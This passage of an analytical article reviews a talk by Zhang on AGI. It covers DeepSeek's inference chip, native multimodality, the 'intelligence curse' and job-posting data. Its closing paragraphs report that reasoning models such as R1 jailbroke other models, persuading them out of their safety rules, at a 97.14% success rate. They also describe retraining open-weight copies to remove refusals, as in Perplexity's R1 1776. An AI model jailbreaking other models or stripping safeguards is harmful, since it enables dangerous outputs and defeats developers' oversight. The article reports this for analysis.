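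DeepSeek is also reportedly designing its own inference chip. Reuters first reported the project on 7 July 2026, citing three people with knowledge of it, and TMTPost's *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* relayed the report. According to the report, work began about a year earlier and was still at an early stage. DeepSeek had not commented. The chip could make it cheaper to serve users and free other processors for training, but it would not replace the processors DeepSeek trains on.

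Wang's remark is largely consistent with this evidence. DeepSeek is now working on the model, the software and the chip at once. It has also raised a lot of money to expand, which suggests that Chinese developers need scale too.

### AGI and the intelligence curse

In Judgment 10, Zhang describes native multimodality as the route developers must take to AGI. A natively multimodal model handles text, images and sound from the start instead of combining separate parts. The slide lists systems from Google, Alibaba and others, but nothing from DeepSeek. V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous, work only with text, so they were not on Zhang's route. DeepSeek did release Janus-Pro, a small model that both interprets and generates images, a week after R1. The company took Zhang's route in September 2026 with V4.1 Flash, which TMTPost's *DeepSeek“推倒重来”* describes as natively multimodal.

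Zhang does not predict when AGI will arrive or whether a Chinese developer will reach it first. Zhang ends the talk by discussing how AGI would affect people. According to 36Kr's summary, Zhang believes AGI "should amplify human value" and sees the danger as the "intelligence curse", which the summary translates as the "curse of intelligence".

On the slide, Zhang credits the idea to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The essays model it on the resource curse, in which a government that lives off oil neglects its population because it has little need for people to be skilled or contented. Governments and companies today pay wages and fund schools and welfare partly because they depend on people's work. If AGI does the work, whoever controls it can prosper without them, and the incentive to invest in people disappears. People lose their income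 first and then their political influence, because they can no longer threaten to withhold their labour.

Zhang illustrates this with a company pyramid in which AI replaces entry-level staff first and works upwards until only the chief officers are left. Judgment 27 reports that between 2024 and 2025, job postings fell by 9.0% for individual staff, 5.7% for middle managers and 1.7% for senior leaders. But postings of all kinds fell by 8%, so those for individual staff fell only slightly more than average, and the figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak job market. They are consistent with Zhang's pyramid but only weak evidence for it.

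Zhang proposes rewriting incentives rather than stopping the technology. The final question on the slides is how to make clever machines keep needing people. Zhang doesn't specify in the headings which incentives should change or who should change them.

Zhang doesn't mention DeepSeek or open weights in this part of the talk, but open weights are relevant to both parts of the curse. One part is that a few organisations control AI, and open weights weaken that control because anyone with enough hardware can run the model. The other part is that employers stop needing workers. A free model makes that worse, if anything, since replacing someone with R1 is cheaper than using a system that charges by the token. Whether DeepSeek's policy eases the curse depends on which effect matters more, which Zhang doesn't address.

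Zhang's call for built-in security is more closely connected to DeepSeek, though Zhang doesn't make the connection. In Judgment 29, Zhang argues that developers should design safety into AI from the beginning instead of patching it afterwards. Zhang warns on the slide that reasoning models can "jailbreak" other models, talking them out of their safety rules, with a success rate of 97.14%. That figure matches the result in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), an experiment in which four reasoning models tried to persuade nine others to give harmful answers. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both open-weight, were two of the four attackers.

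Built-in safety is also hardest to achieve with open weights. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to other people's copies of published weights, and users can retrain those copies to remove the developer's restraints. The American search company Perplexity showed how easily this can be done when, within a month of R1's release, it retrained the model to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. It published the result as R1 1776. Many people welcomed that change, but the same method can remove a refusal to help with a weapon.
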